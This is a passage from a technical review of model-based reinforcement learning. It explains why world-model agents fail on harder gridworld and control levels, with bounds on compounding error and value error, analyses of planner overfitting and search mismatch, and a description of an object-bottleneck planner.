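| Anti-goal | Yes | 1.1–4.8 | 13–52 |
| Extract-Peg | Yes | 1.1–4.4 | 3.6–54 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 1.0–5.8 | 0.6–1,026 |

The largest multiples look worse than they are because the exact-state models started with tiny errors. The 476-fold rise on Stack-T took one model's error from about 0.000005 to about 0.002, and its planner still succeeded 71% of the time. Errors in free space also predict success poorly. On Cube-Hop, the Sensorimotor World Model's error rose 84-fold, but its success rate went up slightly. On TwoRoom's Route variant, DriftWorld's error fell by 99%, but its success rate dropped by 17 points. Many paths lead to a goal in open space, so a planner can tolerate some errors there. The next section covers agents that act badly although their models are accurate.

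To look for the shortcut directly, Nam and colleagues measured action sensitivity. They held a training state $s$ fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with each action $a'$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}$ of nine, and recorded how far the model's internal representation $\phi$ moved:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert_2.$$

A model that ignored the action would have a sensitivity of zero. In all four base tasks, sensitivity was lower where the goal left the expert least choice. In Push-T, for example, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because in some cases the actions there may really matter less. Comparing the model's sensitivity with the changes that the same actions produce in the simulator would show whether the model underestimates their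 effects.

The Sensorimotor World Model shares LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor design, but its training also requires it to infer the action taken between two consecutive states, which discourages it from discarding the effects of actions. It kept its full success rate on Avoid-T, where LeWorldModel's fell by two thirds. On Stack-T, however, its success rate fell further than LeWorldModel's. Preserving information about actions seems to help with movement in open space but is clearly not enough for tasks that involve contact.

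### Leaving the usual route

A planner tends to choose paths whose value its model overestimates, so it can lead the agent to places where the model has little data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates this with an environment of four regions. From the first region, one action leads to the second and from there to the fourth, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Another action leads to the third region, where every reward is negative. The agent that collects the data almost never enters the third region, so the model learns next to nothing about it and wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of it. The best policy according to the model therefore goes straight to that part.

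Large errors on rare transitions barely change the training loss. If one transition in 10,000 comes from the third region, an error of 20 on its reward adds only 0.002 to the average error. A planner will also strongly favour the prediction, because with γ = 0.9, earning 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of only 10.

Researchers call it out-of-trajectory failure when a learned model goes wrong because the agent has left the paths that produced its data. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, traced it to a process they named policy confounding. As an agent settles on a policy, its own behaviour creates correlations that hold only while it keeps behaving that way. In their Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to visit. An agent that always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple no longer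 needs to remember the signal, since its position reveals which one it saw. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which moved agents from one path to the other. Trained agents could no longer pick the right goal, although they could have reached the same positions in the original maze.

The same thing happened when the agent could see everything it needed. In a second maze, called Diversion, the best route never enters the bottom row, so an agent can learn to ignore the part of its observation that says which row it is in. In the altered mazes, a roadblock forces it into that row. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data, at first improved in both the original and altered mazes, but got worse in the altered ones once they had committed to one route. DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, kept performing optimally in both. Cutting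 DQN's memory in the Frozen T-Maze from 100,000 experiences to 10,000 made its performance decline too, unless it kept exploring.

These agents were model-free, but a world model learns from data with the same correlations. Its encoder can drop a feature that made no difference on the agent's usual route, and its predictions then go wrong on other routes. Extra lava has much the same effect as the roadblock, because it closes the usual route and pushes the agent into places it had learned to avoid.

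Delgrange and colleagues show that merging states in a representation can be damaging when the policy changes. In their example, an agent treats two states as identical because it behaves the same way in both. A new action gives a reward of 2 in the common state but −2/ε in the other, which occurs with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, an agent that switches to this action gains 2 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the remaining time, for an average of −0.2. To reduce this risk, they limit each policy update so that no action's probability changes by more than a set factor. This keeps the policy close to the model's data during training, but it cannot do so at test time, when the level itself forces the agent away from that data.

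### Overfitting to early data

A world model in reinforcement learning trains on a growing dataset, and the first data come from an agent that can barely perform the task. If the model trains on these early data too many times, it may fit them so closely that it learns poorly from later data. This could reduce its accuracy particularly on harder levels, if they require manoeuvres that the agent performs only late in training.

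*The Primacy Bias in Model-based RL* (Qiao, Lyu and Li, 2024) demonstrated the effect with MBPO, a background planner from 2019. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO normally updates its model once every 250 steps. Doubling this rate made almost no difference, but multiplying it by five or ten significantly reduced performance. Updating the policy more often did not cause a similar drop, perhaps because the model supplies it with plenty of new, slightly noisy data.

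In a failed run with a high update rate, the data were good enough, but the model failed to learn from them. The researchers tested whether poor data were to blame, since a bad model produces a bad policy, which then collects uninformative experience. They used the policy from the failed run to collect the starting data for a new run with the same update rate. The new agent learned faster and ended with a higher return.

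Periodically resetting part of the world model to random values helped MBPO on three of four tasks at ten times the normal rate. It also lowered the model's error on data from a separate, near-optimal agent. The benefit for DreamerV2 was doubtful, because its average score over 20 control tasks rose only from 687 to 700, with overlapping confidence intervals.

*Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard, 2023) had earlier proposed adjusting the update rate automatically. The method sets aside some of the agent's experience and measures the model's error on it every 500 steps. It multiplies the update rate by 1.3 if the error has fallen since the last check, because the model can still learn from its data, and divides the rate by 1.3 if the error has risen.

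The method raised DreamerV2's average score by roughly 300% on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of experience in each. Most of this improvement seems to have come from reducing underfitting. DreamerV2 normally updates once every 16 steps in these games, and the method increased this to about once every four. Fixed rates of one update every two or four steps did about as well. Overfitting appeared only at one update per step, which made the results worse.

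Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and neither tested agents on harder levels. Dorka and colleagues say that they study overfitting within one task. Their held-out data come from the same levels and the same agent as the training data, so the check can detect a model that memorises its training data but not one that was never trained on crowded boards. Using some harder levels for the check would address this, but those levels could then no longer serve as an unbiased test.

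### How errors grow with length

Longer solutions make matters worse even if the model is no less accurate at each step. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the imagined and true states after $k$ steps, starting from $d_0 = 0$. Two things contribute to it at every step. The model makes a new error, of size at most $e$ when it starts from a true state. It also starts from a state that is already wrong, and may enlarge that difference by a factor of up to $L$. Therefore

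$$d_k \le L\,d_{k-1} + e.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $d_1 \le e$, then $d_2 \le e(1+L)$, then $d_3 \le e(1+L+L^2)$. The sum of the series, for $L$ above 1, is

$$d_k \le e\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, the bound is 0.07 after 5 steps and 1.87 after 20, about 25 times as large. If $L$ is exactly 1, errors add up without growing, and the bound after 20 steps is 0.20. If $L$ is below 1, the model shrinks old errors and the total never exceeds $e/(1-L)$.

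A harder task can increase all three quantities. A longer route raises $k$. Tight spaces can raise $L$, because a tiny difference in position determines whether a drone hits an obstacle. Unfamiliar combinations raise $e$, so a value measured on training levels may be far too low for harder ones.

In a gridworld, each predicted cell is either right or wrong, so it is more natural to count mistakes. The chance of a rollout without mistakes falls with its length in the same way as an agent's chance of surviving a route. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a mistake, the model has a 36% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right.

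Error often grows more slowly than the bound permits. In AnyGoal, the squared error of the image-based models on the base tasks was 6 to 23 times as high after five model calls as after one. If errors simply added up, it would be 25 times as high, so these short rollouts give no clear sign of exponential growth. Error also grew only gradually in the rollouts that guided Zanatta and colleagues' drone when it flew without sensors.

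### From model error to value error

An inaccurate rollout matters only if it changes the agent's estimate of what its actions are worth. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how large this effect can be. Suppose that, in every state and for every action, the model's predicted reward is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and that it assigns at most a share $\varepsilon_P$ of the probability to the wrong next states. If true values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, then for any fixed policy π, the value $\hat{V}^\pi$ computed in the model and the true value $V^\pi$ satisfy

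$$\left|\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma\,\varepsilon_P V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the largest error in predicted return that the model's mistakes at one step can cause. Dividing by 1 − γ sums this error over all future steps, with each step discounted by a further factor of γ. If a planner finds the best policy in the model, that policy's return in the real environment is at most twice the bound below the optimum, because the model can overestimate the return of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the truly best one, each by up to the bound.

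On the lava board, $V_{\max}$ is 1. With perfect reward predictions, $\varepsilon_P$ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.09. Longer routes need a discount factor closer to 1, because otherwise a distant goal is worth almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, however, the bound rises to 0.99, which covers almost the whole range of possible values, from 0 to 1.

Both bounds describe the worst case. The first assumes that every new error is as large as possible, all errors push in the same direction, and the model always enlarges them by the full factor. The simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere, so if a deterministic model gets a single transition wrong in a state the agent never visits, $\varepsilon_P$ is 1 and the bound is useless. In practice, errors can cancel out or affect things irrelevant to the reward. An agent that replans at every step also starts each search from the true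 state. The bounds are therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how badly an agent will do.

Delgrange and colleagues derive a more usable guarantee from the model's average training losses, but it holds only while the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. On harder levels, worst-case guarantees tend to be too loose, and those based on averages may no longer apply.

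### What competence at long tasks implies about the model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at sufficiently long goals must have learned an accurate world model, whether or not its designers gave it one.

The theorem concerns goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-f$ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

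$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

The proof relies on observing which option an agent pursues when given an either-or goal. For instance, the agent might have to attempt a move many times and choose between the goals "succeed at most 30 times" and "succeed more than 30 times". A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the number at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the chance of success. For $P$ = 0.5 and $f$ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 with 11 subgoals and 0.07 with 101. Richens and colleagues also prove that when goals depend only on the very next step, even an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

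The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the full state and acts deterministically, and that it can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and, with a less accurate estimate, to agents that act partly at random. It also notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, even optimal behaviour need not reveal the transition probabilities.

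In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. The theorem's guarantee is less useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the error bound with 101 subgoals is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without encoding anything about a 1% chance of disaster.

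The theorem covers new goals in one environment but does not cover new environments. Richens and colleagues say those require strictly more knowledge. The lava boards also break one of the theorem's assumptions, because an agent that steps into lava cannot get back and no action turns one map into another. An agent that is competent on sparse boards therefore may not have an accurate model of crowded ones. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

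## Why can the agent act badly when its model is accurate?

Even a perfect world model predicts only the steps that the planner simulates. Beyond those steps, the planner relies on a value estimate that the agent learned on easier levels.

### Beyond the last imagined step

The state at the end of an imagined path is its leaf. For a path of *n* steps, the planner's score combines the predicted rewards with the value estimate at the leaf:

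$$\text{Score} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\,\hat{r}_{t+k} + \gamma^n\,V(\hat{s}_{t+n}).$$

If no path on the lava board reaches the goal within five steps, every predicted reward is 0 and the score depends entirely on the value estimate.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the planner compares two five-step paths, one starting east and the other north. The world model predicts every step of both correctly. The eastern path ends close to the goal, but a band of lava forces a detour, so the goal is still 12 moves away. The northern path ends six moves from the goal with nothing in the way.

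| First move | Moves left at the leaf | True leaf value | Estimated leaf value | True score | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 12 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| North | 6 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The agent goes east, although that route takes 17 moves and the northern one takes 11. The estimate of 0.73 would be right if the eastern leaf were four moves from the goal, as it would be without the lava. An agent trained on sparse boards could easily learn to judge value by straight-line distance, because long barriers were rare there. Searching again after each move may reveal the barrier once the agent is close enough, but by then it has wasted several moves.

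Longer solutions make this kind of mistake more likely. A five-step search can find a goal five moves away without using the value estimate, but it has to rely on the estimate when the goal is 20 moves away. Discounting also brings the values of distant states closer together. Leaves five and seven moves from the goal differ in value by 0.12, while leaves 20 and 22 moves away differ by only 0.026. An error of 0.05 could therefore make the planner prefer the leaf 22 moves away to the one 20 moves away, but could not reverse the choice between five and seven. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces the difference at 20 moves further, to 0.016. And if all the training boards had short solutions, the agent never learned the value of a state 20 moves from the goal.

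However, value estimates can generalise to much larger problems. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) gave their agent the exact rules of each puzzle and trained a network to estimate the value of each action. The network represents a state as relations between objects, such as one block resting on another. After training on block-stacking problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the agent solved problems with 488 blocks by choosing actions from the estimated values alone, without search.

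Choosing actions this way requires only that the value estimates correctly rank the actions available in the current state, whereas a best-first search compares leaves from different parts of the tree. If the estimates are too low by 10 in one region and by 30 in another, the ranking within each state can still be correct, but the search can favour the first region even when the second is better. Adding search to a good policy can therefore lead to worse actions, even with an exact model.

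### Running the plans that the planner rejected

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how well planners choose among action sequences by running the sequences the planners had considered. The planners used two released image-based world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. Instead of a learned value estimate, they scored each sequence by the distance between the latent state it was predicted to reach and the latent state of a goal image. This distance has the same role as a leaf value.

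In a maze task with a small search budget, JEPA-WM's final candidates included a successful sequence in 90.3% of 144 episodes. The sequence with the best score succeeded in only 56.2%, compared with 34.0% for one picked at random. To test whether prediction errors were the cause, Zhang and Li rescored the candidates using the states they actually reached. They measured the loss from each choice on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. Rescoring reduced this loss from 0.61 to 0.06, so inaccurate predictions had caused most of the bad choices.

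The result was different in Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into place. Using the true outcomes reduced the loss only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even with perfect predictions, the planner would have chosen badly among its final candidates because its distance measure was faulty. This is direct evidence that accurate prediction would not fix some poor choices, although the task was familiar.

A larger search budget raised the success rate of a single Push-T plan from 12.5% to 67.4%, because most candidates were good by the last round. In that round, the best-scored candidate did no better than a random one. Replanning also raised the success rate in the maze from 77.1% to 91.0%. An agent can therefore succeed often even when the score it uses to rank plans is unreliable, at least in tasks where it can recover from a poor choice.

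### When search helps and when it harms

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a case where search fails although both the model and the values are exact. The agent must move along a chain of states. At each state, one of *A* actions moves it forward and all the others lead to a dead end. If the planner samples *m* random sequences of *n* actions, its chance of finding one that stays on the chain is

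$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 random action sequences, the chance of sampling the one correct sequence is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. The failure comes entirely from random sampling, since an agent that followed the exact values would never leave the chain.

Their main experiments use two agents with similar networks and training losses. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead before each action. MR.Q learns to predict only to improve its internal representation, and chooses actions with a learned policy. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, and also tested TD-MPC2 without it, on 17 simulated control tasks. Planning improved TD-MPC2's performance on 12 tasks but worsened MR.Q's on 16.

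Differences in model accuracy do not explain why search helps one agent and hurts another. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the average error in MR.Q's predicted returns was 4.0, compared with 41.2 for TD-MPC2. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. These are average errors, however, and a planner can do badly because of a few large errors on the paths it selects.

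Chang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the planner and the value estimate. The planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the value estimate learns the return of a separate policy. Training therefore relies on value estimates for actions that the data may not contain, and those estimates tend to be too high. When they added search to MR.Q, it overestimated values in nearly every task. The overestimation was smallest in Ant, the one task where search helped.

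Their fix is to train ten value functions and use the lowest of the ten estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i\in\{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the learned policy's action there. The agent uses the minimum both in training and when it scores leaves, so a path scores well only if all ten functions give high estimates. The new agent, MRS.Q, also includes a few smaller changes. The table gives average scores over more than 50 tasks. Gym scores are relative to an older model-free algorithm, and the rest are divided by 1,000.

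| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Going back to two value functions lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. The researchers suggest that overestimation does less harm in the Control Suite because its rewards are frequent and its episodes do not end early. On the lava board, rewards are infrequent and episodes can end early. However, all these tests used the agents' training tasks, so they don't show whether the fix helps on harder levels.

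Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on the harm that the mismatch can do in one value update. If β is the policy behind the training data and π the planner's policy, the update can differ between them by at most

$$\gamma\,\lVert \hat{Q}\rVert_\infty\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi\,\Vert\,\beta)},$$

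where $\lVert \hat{Q}\rVert_\infty$ is the largest estimated value and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ measures how different the two policies are in the state where they differ most. With γ = 0.9 and values up to 1, the limit is 0.18 for a divergence of 0.02 and 0.9 for a divergence of 0.5. Their own agent replaces the separate planner with a policy that learns from imagined paths and stays close to the data, which a harder level may not allow.

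### Choosing the best of many imagined plans

Planner overfitting occurs when a planner prefers plans because of errors in its predictions. If 100 plans each have a true return of 0.5, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.75 on average. If another plan has a true return of 0.6, the planner will usually pass it over. With 1,000 plans, the average highest prediction rises to about 0.82.

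Planner overfitting can occur even when the world model is perfect, because the errors can come from the value estimates instead. Searching more moves ahead increases the number of candidate sequences. With three actions, there are 243 sequences of five moves and 59,049 sequences of ten.

An early remedy was to plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one. This shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues. If the true effective horizon is *H* and the planner uses a shorter one, *h*, the loss in return is at most

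$$\underbrace{R_{\max}\,(H-h)}_{\text{from neglecting distant rewards}} + \underbrace{2h^2 R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(2\,|\Pi|\,|S|\,|A|/\delta\right)}{2n}}}_{\text{from errors in the model}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, *n* the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, |*S*| and |*A*| the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at the shorter horizon. Shortening the planner's horizon reduces the harm from model errors but makes the planner more short-sighted. In small random environments with a true discount factor of 0.99, intermediate planning discounts worked best, and the best value rose as the model had more data to learn from.

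Arumugam and colleagues obtained almost the same pattern by having the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. This makes it much less likely to choose a plan that works only if every step goes exactly as predicted. They also limited the complexity of the policy itself by training policy networks of different sizes inside a learned model of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Performance inside the model kept improving with network size, but performance in the real environment got worse beyond about 250 hidden units.

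These remedies may hurt performance on harder levels. With a planning discount of 0.5, a goal 20 moves away is worth about 0.000002, so even a tiny error would hide it. A planner that expects to move at random some of the time may avoid a one-cell gap between lava cells, even if it is the only way through. Arumugam and colleagues would not have seen either problem in their experiments, because they did not test agents on harder tasks than those the agents had modelled.

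### Why imperfect models can reverse rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies whether an imperfect model can at least rank policies correctly. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of policy π under the true transition function *T*, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its return under the model *T′*. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

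The main theorem implies that when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, the model must rank at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are when the model's ranking of all policies matches the real one, or when either the model's or the real transition function gives every policy the same return. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, the model wrongly ranks the new policy above the old one. If no such change exists, the two rankings must be identical. Limiting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem.

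The theorem does not show that a planner will choose a bad policy. An imperfect model may have the same best policy as the real environment and misrank only some of the others, perhaps by a negligible amount. The theorem also applies only to fully observable environments with finitely many states and actions. For a finite set of policies, such as a fixed list of candidate plans, the conditions that would rule out exploitation remain unknown.

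A further result limits how serious the misranking can be. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states, the model and reality cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the effective horizon. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the longest safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps would require δ to be about a hundred times smaller. This is a worst-case limit, so longer tasks will not necessarily go wrong, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows.

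### Low prediction error is a different goal from good control

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues point out that designers train world models to predict accurately but use them to earn reward. Most prediction losses penalise errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect a decision. The researchers compared prediction quality with reward for 1,000 models of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward on data from expert behaviour, but there was no clear relationship on data covering a wider range of states.

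They also showed that small model errors can be enough to make the agent act badly. They took a pole-balancing model with which the agent earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the average prediction score improved slightly. Because these changes were deliberate, the experiment shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. However, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that studies have often found no correlation between predictive accuracy and action quality.

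One remedy is to give more weight in training to transitions near the best route. Lambert and colleagues found that this helped when data were scarce, but training only on transitions very close to that route made control worse, because the agent sometimes strayed from it. The risk should be greater on a harder level, where the best route may be elsewhere. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in a single task but critical when the environment changes.

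Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and policy on the same objective, a lower bound on expected return. The policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. Their agent performed about as well as earlier model-based agents, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

### Uncertainty about which level the agent faces

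*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) argues that the best policy for the training levels can be a poor one for new levels, even without the errors in values, search or prediction described so far. A finite set of training levels is consistent with many possible test levels, so training leaves uncertainty about exactly which environment the agent faces.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return on the *N* training levels $M_1,\dots,M_N$. To do well on a new level *M*, the agent should instead maximise its expected return over all the levels that its training leaves possible:

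$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{M_i}(\pi) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\mid M_1,\dots,M_N}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

In the expectation on the right, the identity of the level is hidden from the agent. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The agent may then need to gather information, hedge between possible levels or change course after a failure, all of which can waste time on levels it already knows.

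One example is an agent that guesses the label of an image until it gets it right. With enough training, it can memorise every training label and guess correctly at once, so it gains nothing by learning what to do after a wrong guess. If a new image has a 60% chance of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a fox, an agent that always repeats its best guess will say "cat" forever in 40% of cases. An agent that rules out each wrong answer needs at most three guesses, and 1.5 on average.

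The argument applies less directly to a decision-time planner on the lava board. The whole map is visible and a correct world model can predict the result of any route, so the planner needs more computation rather than more information. But a policy trained on perfectly simulated training boards may never have learned the detours that a harder board requires, and it cannot use the model to work them out when it acts. This would fit Dyna's failure on the turned boards even when it had the true model.

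### Which explanations fit accurate rollouts and bad actions?

The explanations can be told apart by what should restore good actions on an unfamiliar board.

| Explanation | Can it apply with a perfect model? | What should restore good actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values at the leaves | Yes | Exact leaf values from a solver |
| Search that misses good paths | Yes | More samples or a different search order |
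| Planner overfitting | Yes, if the value estimates are wrong | Fewer candidate plans, or exact predictions and values |
| Exploitable model | No | The true model |
| Objective mismatch in the model | No | The true model |
| Uncertainty about the level | Yes, for a policy that does not look ahead | A policy that adapts during the episode, or sufficient search with an accurate model |

Objective mismatch and exploitable models can explain bad actions only when the rollouts are accurate on average but wrong somewhere important. Rollout error fell on the turned lava boards, which is evidence against both explanations. It is not decisive, because the average error can fall even if a few fatal mistakes remain.

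Wrong leaf values fit the evidence better, especially since random search did better than best-first search on those boards. This may have happened because the estimates were too low on the good branches.

The choice of remedy also depends on whether the value estimates are likely to be too high or too low. Chang and colleagues take the minimum over ten value functions, which corrects estimates that are too high. On a harder board, the ten functions would probably disagree most about unfamiliar states, which may include those on the only safe route. Taking the minimum would lower the estimates for that route still further, so a best-first search would be even less likely to explore it.

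## Does it help to plan over objects and subgoals?

The main argument for object-based world models is that if each event in a level involves only a few objects, a model that predicts from those objects alone should keep working when the rest of the level changes. On the lava board, for example, a step involves only the agent and the cell it is about to enter, so extra lava elsewhere should not affect the prediction.

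Subgoals apply a similar idea to time. The agent judges a 20-step route as a few short stretches rather than as a whole, and each stretch may resemble something it met in training.

### How the bottleneck works

Zhao and colleagues designed the bottleneck planner, which did best on the turned lava boards, so that each imagined step has four stages.

1. A network turns each of the 64 cells into an object, a list of 32 numbers. Of these, 24 describe the contents of the cell and eight encode its position. The objects form a set, so their order carries no information.
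2. The model selects objects by attention. It compares several learned queries, which depend on the proposed action, with a key for each object, and a closer match gives the object a larger weight. The model keeps the *k* largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The weighted objects fill a small number of slots, eight in the main version.
3. A further attention layer predicts how the slots change after the action. From the slots before and after, the model also predicts the reward and whether the episode ends.
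4. Each of the 64 objects then queries the predicted slots and takes up any change that concerns it. The weights in this stage need not add up to 1, so a cell can take up nothing and stay as it was.

The position numbers never change during a prediction. When the agent moves east, the model changes only the contents of two cells. Training can therefore compare each predicted cell with the cell at the same position in the true next state, which makes the error easy to calculate. If positions could change too, training would have to match predicted objects with true ones, and the usual matching methods are slow and can produce poor matches.

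The model also has to fill the slots from individual cells. Ordinary self-attention mixes the contents of all the objects, so applying it to the contents before selection would put information about the whole board into every slot and defeat the purpose of the bottleneck.

Self-attention over the full board compares 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of objects in a single layer. With eight slots, selection and writing back each take 64 × 8 = 512 comparisons and prediction takes another 64, so one imagined step takes about 1,088, roughly a quarter as many. On a 12×12 board, one step would take 2,368 comparisons, about a ninth of the 20,736 needed for full self-attention.

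This saving applies only to the world model. The value estimate, which was probably the weak part of these agents on the turned boards, still uses all 64 objects. The bottleneck can therefore help the agent only by improving the encoder that the two components share or the predictions used in the search.

### Which parts of the bottleneck matter

Zhao and colleagues compared bottlenecks with different numbers of slots on turned boards at the training density, with 20 training runs for each version. Bottlenecks with four and eight slots did about equally well, and better than those with two or 16. The 16-slot version did worse even though it selected almost all the relevant cells, presumably because the extra slots let in irrelevant ones.

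Keeping only the largest weights also worked better than ordinary soft attention, which gives every object some weight. A calculation suggests why this could matter even more on larger boards. Each object's attention weight is proportional to *e* raised to its matching score. Suppose the cell ahead of the agent scores 3 and every other cell scores 0.

| Board | Weight on the cell ahead, soft attention | Weight on the cell ahead, top eight only |
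|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 24% | 74% |
| 12×12 | 12% | 74% |

Under soft attention, each extra irrelevant cell takes weight from the relevant one, whereas top-*k* attention keeps a fixed number of cells, so the size of the board makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they compared the two types of attention only on boards of the training size. On the training boards, the top-*k* version learned faster at first, but the two ended with similar prediction accuracy, so measuring accuracy there would not have shown which one would do better on the turned boards.

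The bottleneck planner has an additional training loss that trains it to infer the action from the slots before and after a step, as the Sensorimotor World Model does from consecutive states. The loss improved success on the turned boards, especially when the bottleneck was small. Zhao and colleagues used it in all the main results for the bottleneck planner, but they do not list it among the training losses for the planner without a bottleneck. Part of the difference between the two planners may therefore come from this loss and not from selecting objects.

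According to Zhao, the researchers first tried a hard selection, in which each object is either in or out, but this failed. The model had to learn what actions do before it could learn which objects to pick, but it could not learn what actions do until it picked the right objects often enough. With the top-*k* version, the remaining weights can shift gradually, so the model learns to select and to predict at the same time.

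In individual examples, the trained model's selection includes the cell ahead when the agent considers stepping forward. When the agent considers turning, which changes only its own cell, the attention to other cells looks fairly random, and in two examples it included the goal for no reason the researchers could identify. The near-perfect coverage of relevant cells therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck keeps irrelevant ones out.

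### When many objects matter at once

Eight slots are plenty for the lava task, because each step involves only one or two cells. Events with many effects but a single cause may also fit. If one switch opens 20 doors, for example, the model can update every door from the same slot.

An outcome that depends on many objects is harder to predict through a bottleneck with a fixed number of slots. A Sokoban level ends when every box is on a target, so predicting the end requires the positions of all the boxes. A model with eight slots can represent four boxes separately, but with 12 boxes, some slots would have to hold more than one box, which was never necessary on the four-box training levels. The bottleneck could therefore be too small for larger test levels, even though the rules are the same.

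The experiments do not test this case. Their most demanding dependency is in the key-and-chest variant, which adds only the key to the prediction. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the design only in gridworlds and that it can need careful tuning for new types of environment.

### Finding the objects in an image

On the lava boards, the researchers defined each cell as an object, and the environment gives its contents as three integers. A robot's camera provides only an image, so the model has to infer which parts belong to the same object.

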